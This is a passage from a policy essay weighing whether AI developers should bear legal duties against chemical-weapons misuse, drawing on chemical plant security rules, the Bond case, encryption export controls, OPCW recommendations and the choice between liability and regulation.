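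By 2012, five years into the programme, officials hadn't approved a single plan. New managers then approved more than 800 in 18 months, but C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground* reported in 2014 that reviewing and inspecting all of the more than 4,000 covered sites would take at least another three years. Such delays would be a bigger problem for AI, because a fence designed in 2007 is still useful in 2012, whereas hardly anyone would still be using an AI model five years after its developer submitted a safety plan.

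At a Senate hearing in 2019, while the programme was still running, industry witnesses complained of excessive rules, intrusive inspections and conflicts with other regulations. A Homeland Security official answered that only 4 of some 3,500 regulated facilities had received enforcement actions for compliance failures, according to C&EN's *Senate debates antiterrorism bill for US chemical industry*. This figure could mean that nearly all facilities complied, or that the inspectors were lenient.

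Congress let the programme's authority lapse in late July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a renewal, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate, Axios (2023) reported. He objected that the rules favoured big businesses that could afford compliance officers and duplicated other agencies' work. His first objection resembles Jeremy Howard's complaint that liability for AI models would leave AI development to companies with large legal departments.

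It's not clear that smaller firms agreed with Paul. Kate Donahue, the president of a specialty chemical company in Connecticut, told C&EN in 2014 that a longer authorisation would help her company and others like it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade body, also wants the programme back, and its *Congress Must Act* calls the programme "an important tool in the fight against terrorism". One company president and a trade body can't speak for every small manufacturer, but the rules are unlikely to have been crippling if regulated firms are asking Congress to restore them.

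Paul also argued that private insurance had kept chemical plants secure before the government got involved, since companies had to insure expensive plants (quoted in ICIS, *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, 2024). Insurance does give an owner a reason to protect the plant, but a much weaker reason to protect strangers from stolen chemicals, because a court may well hold the thief liable instead of the owner. An AI company's insurer would likewise have a weaker incentive to prevent harm to strangers when someone misuses the company's models.

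CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that, with the programme still lapsed, CISA can no longer require companies to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. CISA still offers voluntary help, but GAO found that its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and that it had cut most on-site assessments. GAO recommended a voluntary way for companies to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't access, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation.

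Nobody knows how much the programme improved safety. Its watchlist checks covered about 500,000 people and identified 13 who were on the list. The checks cost the government about $4 million over eight years, or some $300,000 per match. That figure is weak evidence for or against the programme, because a match doesn't mean the person was planning an attack, and the checks may have deterred others from applying for jobs. CISA hasn't assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO judged the old inspection data too unreliable to use. Terrorist attacks on chemical plants are also too rare for three years without the programme to show whether it prevented any.

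For 16 years, contrary to the toolmaker's premise, the United States placed special duties on lawful businesses because outsiders might misuse what they held. But the lapse of those duties also gives the toolmaker some support. Plants that store the chemicals are still subject to rules on accidents and pollution, and to some on port security. But if federal law required an AI developer to plan against chemical terrorism, the developer would now have a greater duty in that respect than most of those plants. That would be an odd set of priorities, though restoring the rules for plants would fix it as well as exempting the developer would.

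### *Bond v. United States*

Laws against chemical weapons have to be broad, since almost any poison could serve as one. The case of Carol Anne Bond showed how broadly a prosecutor could apply them. Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania whose husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door handles, mailbox and front door, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

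The appeals court upheld the conviction because the statute's wording covered what Bond had done, but remarked that this wording turned "each kitchen cupboard" in America into a potential chemical weapons cache. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, though the justices gave different reasons. Congress had passed the law to carry out a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress would have had to say clearly that it also meant to reach purely local crimes, which the states normally punish. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the statute plainly did cover Bond, and that the majority had rewritten it in a way that left nobody sure what it prohibited. He and two other justices would have held that the treaty power didn't authorise Congress to punish her.

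*Bond* gives some support to the fear that a vague AI law would cover too much. A duty to stop a model from ever helping with a "chemical weapon", in the treaty's sense, would cover advice to a jealous spouse as well as to a terrorist group. A developer would then have to treat every question about a household poison as a weapons question. Legislators could avoid that by defining the term by scale of harm, for instance by requiring a risk of mass casualties.

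The decision doesn't protect developers in any more direct way. Bond used the chemicals herself, so the case decided nothing about suppliers. It also depended on the division of power between the federal government and the states over ordinary crime, and the majority did not decide the constitutional limits of the treaty power. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not consider whether Congress could have relied on its power over interstate commerce. A federal duty on companies that sell AI services nationwide would probably rest on that power, and if Congress stated the duty clearly, *Bond* would give developers little basis for challenging it.

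### Encryption software

The strongest example on the toolmaker's side is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States kept most strong encryption software on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

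The internet made export controls on encryption hard to sustain. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

For commercial products, the government's main test was the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Companies could fairly easily get approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000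 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then, the limit was forcing American companies to sell foreign customers products whose encryption could be broken with ordinary workstations.

President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list at the end of 1996. In January 2000, new rules allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Some reviews, reporting requirements and embargoes remain, and military products still face stricter controls, but a shop or a bank can now use strong encryption almost anywhere without thinking about export law.

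The US government relaxed its licensing rules for encryption for several reasons. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies were losing sales, and online shopping needed protection from thieves. The government also faced a lawsuit from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code and argued that the rules violated his freedom of speech. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

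The comparison with encryption software works quite well for open-weight models. Anyone can copy the files across a border in minutes, foreign developers publish capable models of their own, and an American rule against release would bind American developers first. Such a rule could also raise the free speech question again. In his 1996 order, Clinton said that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information in it, and a government restricting model files would very likely say the same. A court might accept that argument more easily for a file of billions of numbers than for code that programmers read and discuss, but it's hard to be confident.

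Encryption is a much worse comparison for hosted models. It protects criminals as well as legitimate users, and cryptographers have long warned that thieves could also use any hidden access built for the police. Controls on encryption therefore had to weaken the product for everyone. The developer of a hosted chatbot can block some requests without making the product worse for other users.

Encryption also protects people from crimes that worry governments, such as spying and theft, so its wider use directly made the public safer. A chemical weapons plan does not protect the people it would be used against. General-purpose models have defensive uses, including in medicine and emergency planning, but refusing to help plan an attack barely limits those uses.

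The old encryption controls differed from most of the duties now proposed for AI. The government restricted where companies could sell encryption, but it didn't ask them to test it for dangerous uses or publish a safety plan. A developer can do both without losing foreign customers. The history still shows that a technical limit can become outdated within a few years and that a government may be slow to change it. A threshold of computing power for AI models could become outdated just as quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

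### What the OPCW's specialists recommended

The OPCW, which runs the treaty's inspections, has begun to consider what it should do about AI. In March 2026, the group of specialists who studied the subject for it in 2025 made 16 recommendations, three of which concern the makers of AI tools.

Recommendation 4 is that the organisation's staff keep an up-to-date list of vendors of synthesis-planning tools and similar software, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without identity checks. Staff should also try to make these vendors aware of the risks and promote "active governance approaches". Recommendation 5 is to build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals, so that developers learn what the treaty prohibits. Recommendation 6 is to compile signs of misuse that national authorities could look for. The group's examples include unusual patterns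 of queries on synthesis platforms and people acquiring toxic chemicals with no legitimate reason. The group's definition of misuse covers accidents and ignorance as well as malice.

These three recommendations rely on engagement and monitoring. None includes a licence for developers, a duty to test models or a penalty for vendors that ignore the OPCW's advice. The list of vendors would cover specialised chemistry software first. This fits the group's technical findings but nearly reverses the priorities of the usual AI debate, which focuses mostly on chatbots.

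At the specialists' September 2025 meeting, one subgroup had discussed a more ambitious governance framework, connected to the treaty and including transparency and auditing, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Its members considered whether industry self-regulation, AI safety institutes and international cooperation could be "adapted or extended" under the treaty to limit high-risk uses, particularly of generative models. They also wanted the OPCW to work with developers of generative AI to watch for misuse.

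A group of chemical weapons experts studied AI for a year. For dealing with developers, it recommended conversations and lists but did not propose licensing. Opponents of special oversight can fairly cite this, but it is weak evidence that the experts thought licensing unnecessary, because their job was technical. Political considerations rest with the OPCW's director-general and the member states, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

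The OPCW can ask a vendor to talk, but only a government can require the vendor to hold a licence, check its customers or keep records. This makes the recommendation on signs of misuse difficult to carry out, because unusual patterns of queries appear in a company's own logs, which a national authority can't normally read without a law or the company's consent. A shared list of warning signs may be enough if vendors cooperate. Otherwise, it will mostly help authorities spot suspicious purchases and laboratory work.

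### Oversight without a quantity to declare

Both the treaty and CFATS depend heavily on measuring quantities of chemicals, which makes sense because quantity limits the harm a chemical can do. AI models have no comparable measure. Doubling the computing power used to train a model may make it slightly or much more useful to an attacker, and a thousand copies of a model contain no more knowledge of chemistry than one copy does.

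For a hosted model, the number of users is perhaps the closest equivalent to tonnage. More users mean more people who might try to make a weapon, which raises the number of attempts used to calculate added harm. But an attacker needs only one account, and the developer of an open-weight model can't count its users. Uplift would be a better basis for duties, but measuring it requires trials with real participants, which cost far more than weighing chemicals.

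The schedules also rank chemicals by danger and by peaceful use, and this principle transfers better to AI because a regulator could rank a model's abilities the same way. The ability to plan an ordinary synthesis would be like a Schedule 3 chemical, which is dangerous if misused but constantly needed for legitimate work. Helping someone release a poison in a crowd has almost no peaceful use, so that ability would be closer to Schedule 1 and would bring the strictest duties.

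Declarations would be fairly easy to apply to AI, since a developer can report which models it has built and what its tests found. Inspections would be harder to adapt. At a chemical plant, an inspector can compare what came in with what went out and what remains, and any shortfall needs explaining. An inspector who gets dangerous help from a model has proved that its safeguards can fail, but one who tries and gets none knows only that those particular attempts failed, which is not enough to certify the model as safe.

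The duty to guard against theft also applies to AI developers. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so a developer has to monitor who gains access instead of checking for missing stock, as a chemical plant can. Staff vetting of the kind CFATS required might therefore matter more for AI companies than for chemical plants. Such vetting would be pointless for an open-weight model after release, since anyone can already download the weights.

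Checks on customers also have a precedent. A country that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a state outside the treaty must obtain a certificate that identifies who will use it and for what. Vendors of synthesis-planning tools could ask their customers for a similar statement, and chatbot developers could ask the same of the few users who want help with advanced chemistry without the usual refusals. Requiring every student who uses a chatbot for homework to prove a peaceful purpose would go well beyond the treaty, under which people don't have to do that to buy household chemicals such as bleach.

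Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about dual-use industries. Governments oversee some lawful businesses because of what other people might do with their products. They have usually imposed the strictest duties on a small share of firms, those holding the most dangerous materials, and left the rest alone. Imposing strict duties on a few developers whose models measurably help with chemical attacks would follow that pattern, but imposing them on a start-up that adapts a small model for customer service would not. Such a start-up resembles the 93% of American chemical facilities that never had to write a CFATS security plan.

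## Whom to regulate, and whether before or after harm

The toolmaker's last premise is that controls on chemicals and users work better than duties on AI developers. If so, a government that concentrates on developers is misdirecting its effort, even if models add real danger and other dual-use industries have long had inspectors. Testing the premise means asking whom the law should bind, and whether the government should set rules before anyone is harmed or let victims sue afterwards.

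### The case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published in July 2023, nine months before he commented on the California bill. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of requiring licences to release or even develop them. Howard argued that a model is only a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and does nothing until someone connects it to a system that acts in the world. He concluded that because a model harms nobody until someone uses it, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

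The fact that any harm would come later doesn't settle whether to regulate AI developers before it occurs. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making a nerve agent as a weapon, even though the agent harms nobody while it is sealed in a flask. A language model deserves far gentler treatment because it has so many peaceful uses.

Howard's practical argument is better. If a law requires developers to guarantee that a model will never help a criminal, they can comply only by keeping the full model to themselves and offering the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT. A few companies would then set the terms on which everyone else could use the technology, and many people would have a reason to steal it. The law would also be hard to enforce, because people can train a model by pooling ordinary gaming computers over the internet, and officials would have to monitor private computers to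 stop them.

Howard wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications instead, and to consider securing sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories. Anyone planning to connect an AI system to such infrastructure would have to disclose the plan, and some connections would need safety checks and an audit first. This suits chemistry well because the rule could cover a cloud laboratory that takes orders from an AI agent, whichever company's model the agent runs on.

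His warning about concentrated power assumes that AI will become by far the most powerful technology in history. If progress stops short of that, he wrote, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and let big companies capture some of the market, and "we can live with it". The warning is therefore a good argument against licences and bans on open-weight models, but a weak one against requiring developers to test whether a model helps people plan chemical attacks, since a developer can run the test and still publish the model.

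Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, in AI as Normal Technology, that defences against misuse belong mainly "downstream" of the model, where the attacker tries to use its output. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious website. The email itself is ordinary and the model never sees the website, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The downstream defence is an email scanner. They argue that biology is similar, because most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology.

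In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor place the best defences against biological weapons at the stages where someone buys materials and a supplier screens the order. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, adds some measures that would apply equally to chemistry. Governments could track access to dangerous materials, use AI to judge how risky new compounds are, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. The best point in favour of the toolmaker's premise is that controls on materials work no matter where the attacker learned chemistry.

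The phishing example fits chemistry only partly, because a request for help releasing a poison in a crowd does not look like ordinary email.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Jennifer Wang, Andrew Selbst, Solon Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian point out that a model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and debugs code has no single purpose for a rule to address. Lawmakers who regulate the model anyway have to rely on technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are weak indicators of any particular harm. Wang and her colleagues recommend that regulators target applications and their consequences, use technical properties only as a last resort, and consider the whole "risk chain", the steps from a person's intention to the finished attack.

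They work through the risk chain for biology. A regulator first lists the obstacles at each step, then asks which existing rules depend on those obstacles, and finally asks how AI might weaken them. AI might merge several steps into one, save time, or find a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials. In chemistry, the last possibility is a problem for the toolmaker, who prefers controls on chemicals. Those controls rely partly on lists, and the OPCW's specialists have already warned that synthesis-planning software could reveal gaps in them. The controls may therefore become less reliable as AI improves.

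### Where these critics part company

All these writers would put the main defences outside the model, but they disagree about how much to ask of developers. Howard comes closest to the broad version of the toolmaker argument. He would require developers to disclose how they built their models, and he accepts that a toolmaker may be liable if it was negligent or clearly and directly contributed to the harm. But he distrusts restricted services because they let a company decide what everyone else may do.

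Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in those same services, because the company running them can watch for misuse. In a 2024 essay, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also favour transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. They oppose licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models, partly because a defence that depends on keeping AI in a few hands fails completely once a model leaks.

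A 2026 essay argues that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A duty to test whether models could help design chemical weapons would do the first two to some degree. It would not do the third if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way, and testing restricts a developer much less than a ban on release does. The essay ranks even a rumoured executive order on voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on its scale of extraordinary measures.

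Wang and her colleagues go furthest toward regulating models. They say that a model's distance from the final harm doesn't exempt its developer, since a small number of developers control the systems on which everyone else relies. They also accept rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold:

1. Rules that ignore the technology and address only conduct or harm are clearly impractical.
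2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

They treat catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, as a likely candidate because a remedy that comes after a catastrophe may be worth very little. Chemical weapons meet these conditions less well. Suppliers can stop many chemical plots without knowing anything about AI, so rules that ignore the technology are quite practical. The risk is severe, but it's uncertain how much of it models add, since the one large planning trial in chemistry found no detectable improvement in the science of the plans. On this test, strict rules on models would be hard to justify today on the basis of chemical weapons alone, though a stronger result in a later trial could change that.

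### What rules on use cannot do

Using a chemical weapon is already among the gravest crimes. Someone planning a massacre, and perhaps expecting to die in it, won't be deterred by an additional penalty for misusing a chatbot. Rules on use work much better against those with something to lose, such as a hospital that could have its licence revoked over a faulty diagnostic system.

A law against giving instructions has limits too. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Such a law can apply to a person who coaches a bomber, but it would rarely apply to a company whose software automatically answers millions of strangers.

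The distinction between use and development also blurs when a company runs its own chatbot. If a bank uses a developer's model to judge loan applications, a regulator can impose duties on the bank. But when someone asks ChatGPT about poisons, the only other party involved is the company that developed the model and runs it. A government that wanted to regulate use would therefore end up imposing duties on developers that host their own models.

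Another reason to consider regulating developers is that one company can install a safeguard for all its users at once, while controls on chemicals need the cooperation of many more businesses. The cost per user can also be small. If a safeguard cost $20 million a year and the service had 500 million users (both invented figures), it would cost four cents per user a year.

The operator of a hosted chatbot may also see warning signs that a supplier can't, such as weeks of questions about toxicity, equipment and crowded places. The supplier sees an order, which may look like every other order for the same product. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that judging a whole account after the fact is much easier than deciding whether to answer a single question, because an analyst has more evidence and more time. They add that fear of suspension or prosecution may deter some people.

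Monitoring is still difficult because almost all users are harmless. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and the monitoring software flags 9 of them but also flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged account in 1,100 would belong to an attacker. A company could pay staff to review 10,000 accounts, but it couldn't responsibly report them all to the police. Nobody outside the companies knows the real error rates. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked, which is a reason to require reports.

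### Models and tools beyond a developer's control

All of this assumes that the attacker uses a monitored service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither stop them nor take the model back. As Howard pointed out, the developer therefore can't offer the same guarantees as for an approved closed model, even one trained in exactly the same way, so a law that requires those guarantees in effect bans the release of powerful open-weight models.

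Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the most capable closed models are at most a few months ahead of the publicly available ones. Foreign developers also publish models, and a country that regulates its own companies can't easily stop its residents from downloading those. A hosted chatbot's refusal therefore protects the public only to the extent that attackers have no alternative nearly as good, or don't switch to it.

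The earlier invented example of 20 attempts a decade, each killing 100 people if it succeeds, shows how much depends on this. A hosted model that helps everyone raises the success rate from 1% to 2% and the expected deaths from 20 to 40. Now suppose that the hosted models refuse and that the best open-weight model would raise the success rate only to 1.8%. Expected deaths then depend on what the attackers do:

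| What the 20 attackers do when hosted models refuse | Expected deaths in a decade |
|---|---|
| All switch to the open-weight model | 36 |
| Half switch and half go without | 28 |
| All go without | 20 |

Refusals save between 4 and 20 lives in this example, depending mostly on how many attackers switch to another model, and nobody has good figures for that. Narayanan and Kapoor grant in a 2025 essay that training a model to refuse can create friction for "casual threat actors". Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* calls safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models. Refusals are most likely to stop casual attackers, who are also the least likely to get through a laboratory procedure. They probably matter most for people with some training who don't think to look for another model, or don't trust themselves to run one.

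A government can still regulate open-weight models by requiring tests before release and by placing duties on websites that offer someone else's open-weight model as a service. The operators of these websites can see their users' conversations, just as the developer of a closed model can, and Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed monitoring standards would cover them. No operator would see the conversations of someone who runs the model on a home computer.

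Rules for general-purpose models would also miss some of the software most directly useful for designing a chemical agent, as even leading advocates of such rules recognised. The white paper that Howard criticised deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In a passage he quotes, it gives the example of models that search for toxic compounds, and says that "more targeted regulation" might suit these better. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery software from the 2022 experiment, is that sort of model.

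### Placing the duty on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

When several people could each prevent the same harm, one legal principle places the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the one who can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his work on accidents. A carmaker, for example, can fit better brakes for much less than it would cost every pedestrian to stay away from roads. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle in support of monitoring duties for hosts.

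To apply it, a regulator can divide the cost of each precaution by the expected harm it prevents and start with the lowest figure. No one has published reliable figures of this kind for chemical weapons and AI, but it's possible to say roughly what each party can do:

| Party | What it can do fairly cheaply | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Test the model, refuse clear requests for help with an attack, review suspicious accounts | It sees no purchases or laboratory work, and users can switch to another model |
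| Developer of an open-weight model | Test the model before release, and delay or withhold it | It can do almost nothing after release |
| Cloud host | Monitor users if it offers the model as a service | If it only rents out computers, it can't see much without searching customers' private data |
| Chemical supplier | Check who is buying and why, and refuse doubtful orders | Some chemicals have too many ordinary buyers, and others are on no list |
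| User | Choose not to attack anyone | The few who matter won't comply |

The principle has to place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those who will respond to the law. Without that condition, the whole duty would fall on the user, who could prevent the harm at no cost. A committed attacker would ignore the duty, so imposing it would do no good.

Chemical suppliers are usually the best place to start regulating, because every attacker needs materials but only some need advice. Suppliers of the most dangerous chemicals have relatively few customers, and many countries already require these suppliers to keep records, so an extra check on them costs little.

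The developer may still have reason to act, because the two precautions work at different steps. Suppose that better checks by suppliers would halve the 40 expected deaths in the example, and that a developer's safeguards would cut whatever remains by a fifth. The safeguards alone would save 8 lives. If the suppliers act first, their checks save 20 lives and the safeguards prevent 4 of the remaining 20 deaths. The checks therefore halve the benefit of the safeguards but don't eliminate it. Whether the remaining benefit justifies the cost depends on the particular safeguard.

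The two precautions may also interact. The people who get past suppliers may mostly be skilled chemists who don't need a chatbot, in which case the safeguards would save fewer than 4 lives. But if models help people find chemicals that suppliers don't think to check, the safeguards would save more than 4, because they would also make suppliers' checks harder to evade. So the toolmaker's premise is probably right about priorities, but it is wrong if it means that controls on chemicals make duties on developers pointless.

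The principle also favours narrow duties over sweeping ones. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, May 2026) criticised a proposal for outside bodies that would evaluate whole AI systems, monitor them after release and recertify them whenever they change. It called this "an indirect and often inefficient approach" if the concern is misuse of specific capabilities. The criticism is persuasive for chemical weapons, because testing whether a model helps people plan a chemical attack should cost much less than certifying everything else the model can do.

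Relying on others to prevent the harm also shifts the cost to them. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences are expensive for the rest of society, and say that developers who profit from the good uses of AI should, morally, bear some of the cost of the bad ones. They don't think the law has a tool for making developers do so. Liability might be one.

### Paying for harm or preventing it by rule

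Court rulings on toolmakers make it hard for a victim to win damages from a developer for a stranger's crime. A legislature could make it easier, but it would first have to decide whether the prospect of paying damages would make developers careful enough. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics at Harvard, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

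Liability works well when a firm understands its risks better than officials do, because the firm can then choose its own precautions and pay if they fail. AI developers know their models best, but governments know more about chemical weapons and keep some of that knowledge secret, so neither has all the information it needs. The cost of administration favours liability more clearly, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to check developers every year even though mass chemical attacks are very rare.

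Developers might escape lawsuits after an attack, which is a reason to regulate them beforehand. Victims may never learn that the attacker used a model, particularly if he ran it on his own computer and left no record elsewhere. Even if they do learn this, they may be unable to find out what the developer did about safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability properly after harm.

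A firm's inability to pay favours regulation even more strongly when the harm is enormous. Take a firm worth $50 billion whose product causes $1 trillion in damage. It can pay 5% of the bill before it goes bankrupt, and the other 95% falls on someone else. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of this disaster from 0.2% a year to 0.1%. The saving to society is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

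The saving to the firm, which can never lose more than it has, is:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

If the precaution costs $200 million a year, society would gain five times that amount, but a firm that cares only about its own money won't pay for it. Making the firm liable for the full trillion doesn't change this, because it would still have only $50 billion to pay with. A rule requiring the precaution does help, provided officials know enough to choose the right one. An earlier working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways".

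However, a chemical attack is unlikely to cost close to a trillion dollars. If a court awarded $10 million for each death and $100,000 for each injury (again invented figures), damages for Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo underground, which killed 13 people and injured about 5,500, would come to $680 million. A $50 billion company could pay in full, while a start-up with $20 million could pay about 3%. The argument from bankruptcy is therefore much weaker for chemical weapons than for pandemics, except where the developer is small. Yet small developers, whom damages deter least, are the ones most people want to spare from regulation.

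For a large developer, the main weakness of liability is that victims may not sue or may not win. If they succeed only one time in ten, the company can expect to pay $68 million for $680 million of harm. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by ten when victims do win, and the company could still afford the $6.8 billion. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes changes along these lines: more room for punitive damages (which exceed the victim's loss), compulsory insurance, and strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful.

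Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains strict liability using the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people who do either pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and very dangerous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in July 2026, would apply the same rule to catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. The comparison is less apt when a criminal misuses a model, because a tiger can injure someone without another person deliberately causing the attack.

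Strict liability also leaves two problems unsolved. Victims no longer have to prove that the company was careless, but they normally still have to show that the model contributed to the attack. Nor does strict liability make the company better able to pay damages. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says a single failure could do more damage than any insurer can cover. If so, the developer probably can't cover it either, and the bill would need to be paired with a safety rule.

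Scholars who want developers to be liable for harm disagree about how large a role liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wrote in Lawfare that liability has an important but subsidiary role, and that society should probably prefer regulation if forced to choose. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, replied that liability should play a leading role. He argues that the basic problem is that developers create risks for others without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly.

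Ramakrishnan has since added, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. This matters a great deal for chemistry because much of the evidence on chemical uplift comes from developers' own tests, so punishing a company for what it finds could leave everyone knowing less. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that a developer may likewise prefer not to discover misuse that it can't prevent. They want outsiders to lead such tests, and Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks properly.

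A government can use both regulation before harm and liability after it. Officials will miss some dangers that developers know about, and lawsuits won't address some harms that officials could have prevented. A legal duty to test would limit developers' incentive to stay ignorant of their models' dangers, and liability would give them a reason to do more than the rule requires.

### Whether the courts would adapt better

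Some lawyers think that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Dickinson argues that the general law on injuries, contracts and crimes already covers most of what AI will do, and that judges can extend it case by case as they learn. In his view, a legislature that acts early has to guess how the technology will develop, and large companies help to write rules that agencies then find too cumbersome to update. He wants legal changes made in response to new technology to be "rare, modest, and general".

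A regulatory threshold based on computing power could tempt developers to stay just below it. European rules on genetically modified crops had a similar effect, according to Wang and her colleagues. The rules singled out crops altered with one particular technique, so seed producers used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations instead, a method that the rules didn't cover and that may be at least as risky.

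However, courts can adapt only if they have cases to learn from. In 2025, a federal judge let a mother proceed with a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. If many such cases follow, judges may gradually work out what a careful chatbot company should do for vulnerable users. Mass chemical attacks are too rare for judges to learn this way, and they could start learning only after a massacre. Even for common harms, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) questions whether judges and state legislators have the tools to produce consistent or enforceable rules.

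Dickinson's objection is therefore stronger against detailed technical rules than against a general duty to look for the danger. A statute could require developers to test for chemical misuse and record what they found and did, and leave the courts to decide later whether that was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues propose safety documentation for advanced AI, modelled on that used in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. A duty to test and keep records wouldn't need a fixed measure of computing power, and it would give a court evidence to examine if harm occurred. It would still favour companies that can afford staff to do the paperwork, so Dickinson's worry about large companies would remain.

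## What laws and bills require of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law covering developers of the largest general-purpose models, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to such developers since August 2025. The American laws mainly require a company to write down how it handles catastrophic dangers and then follow those procedures. The European law also requires it to test its models. None of the four laws requires a licence or deals only with chemical weapons.

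### California's vetoed bill

The American laws grew out of *SB 1047*, the California bill that Jeremy Howard criticised in 2024. The California Legislature warned in the bill's opening findings that AI might in future help people create "biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons".

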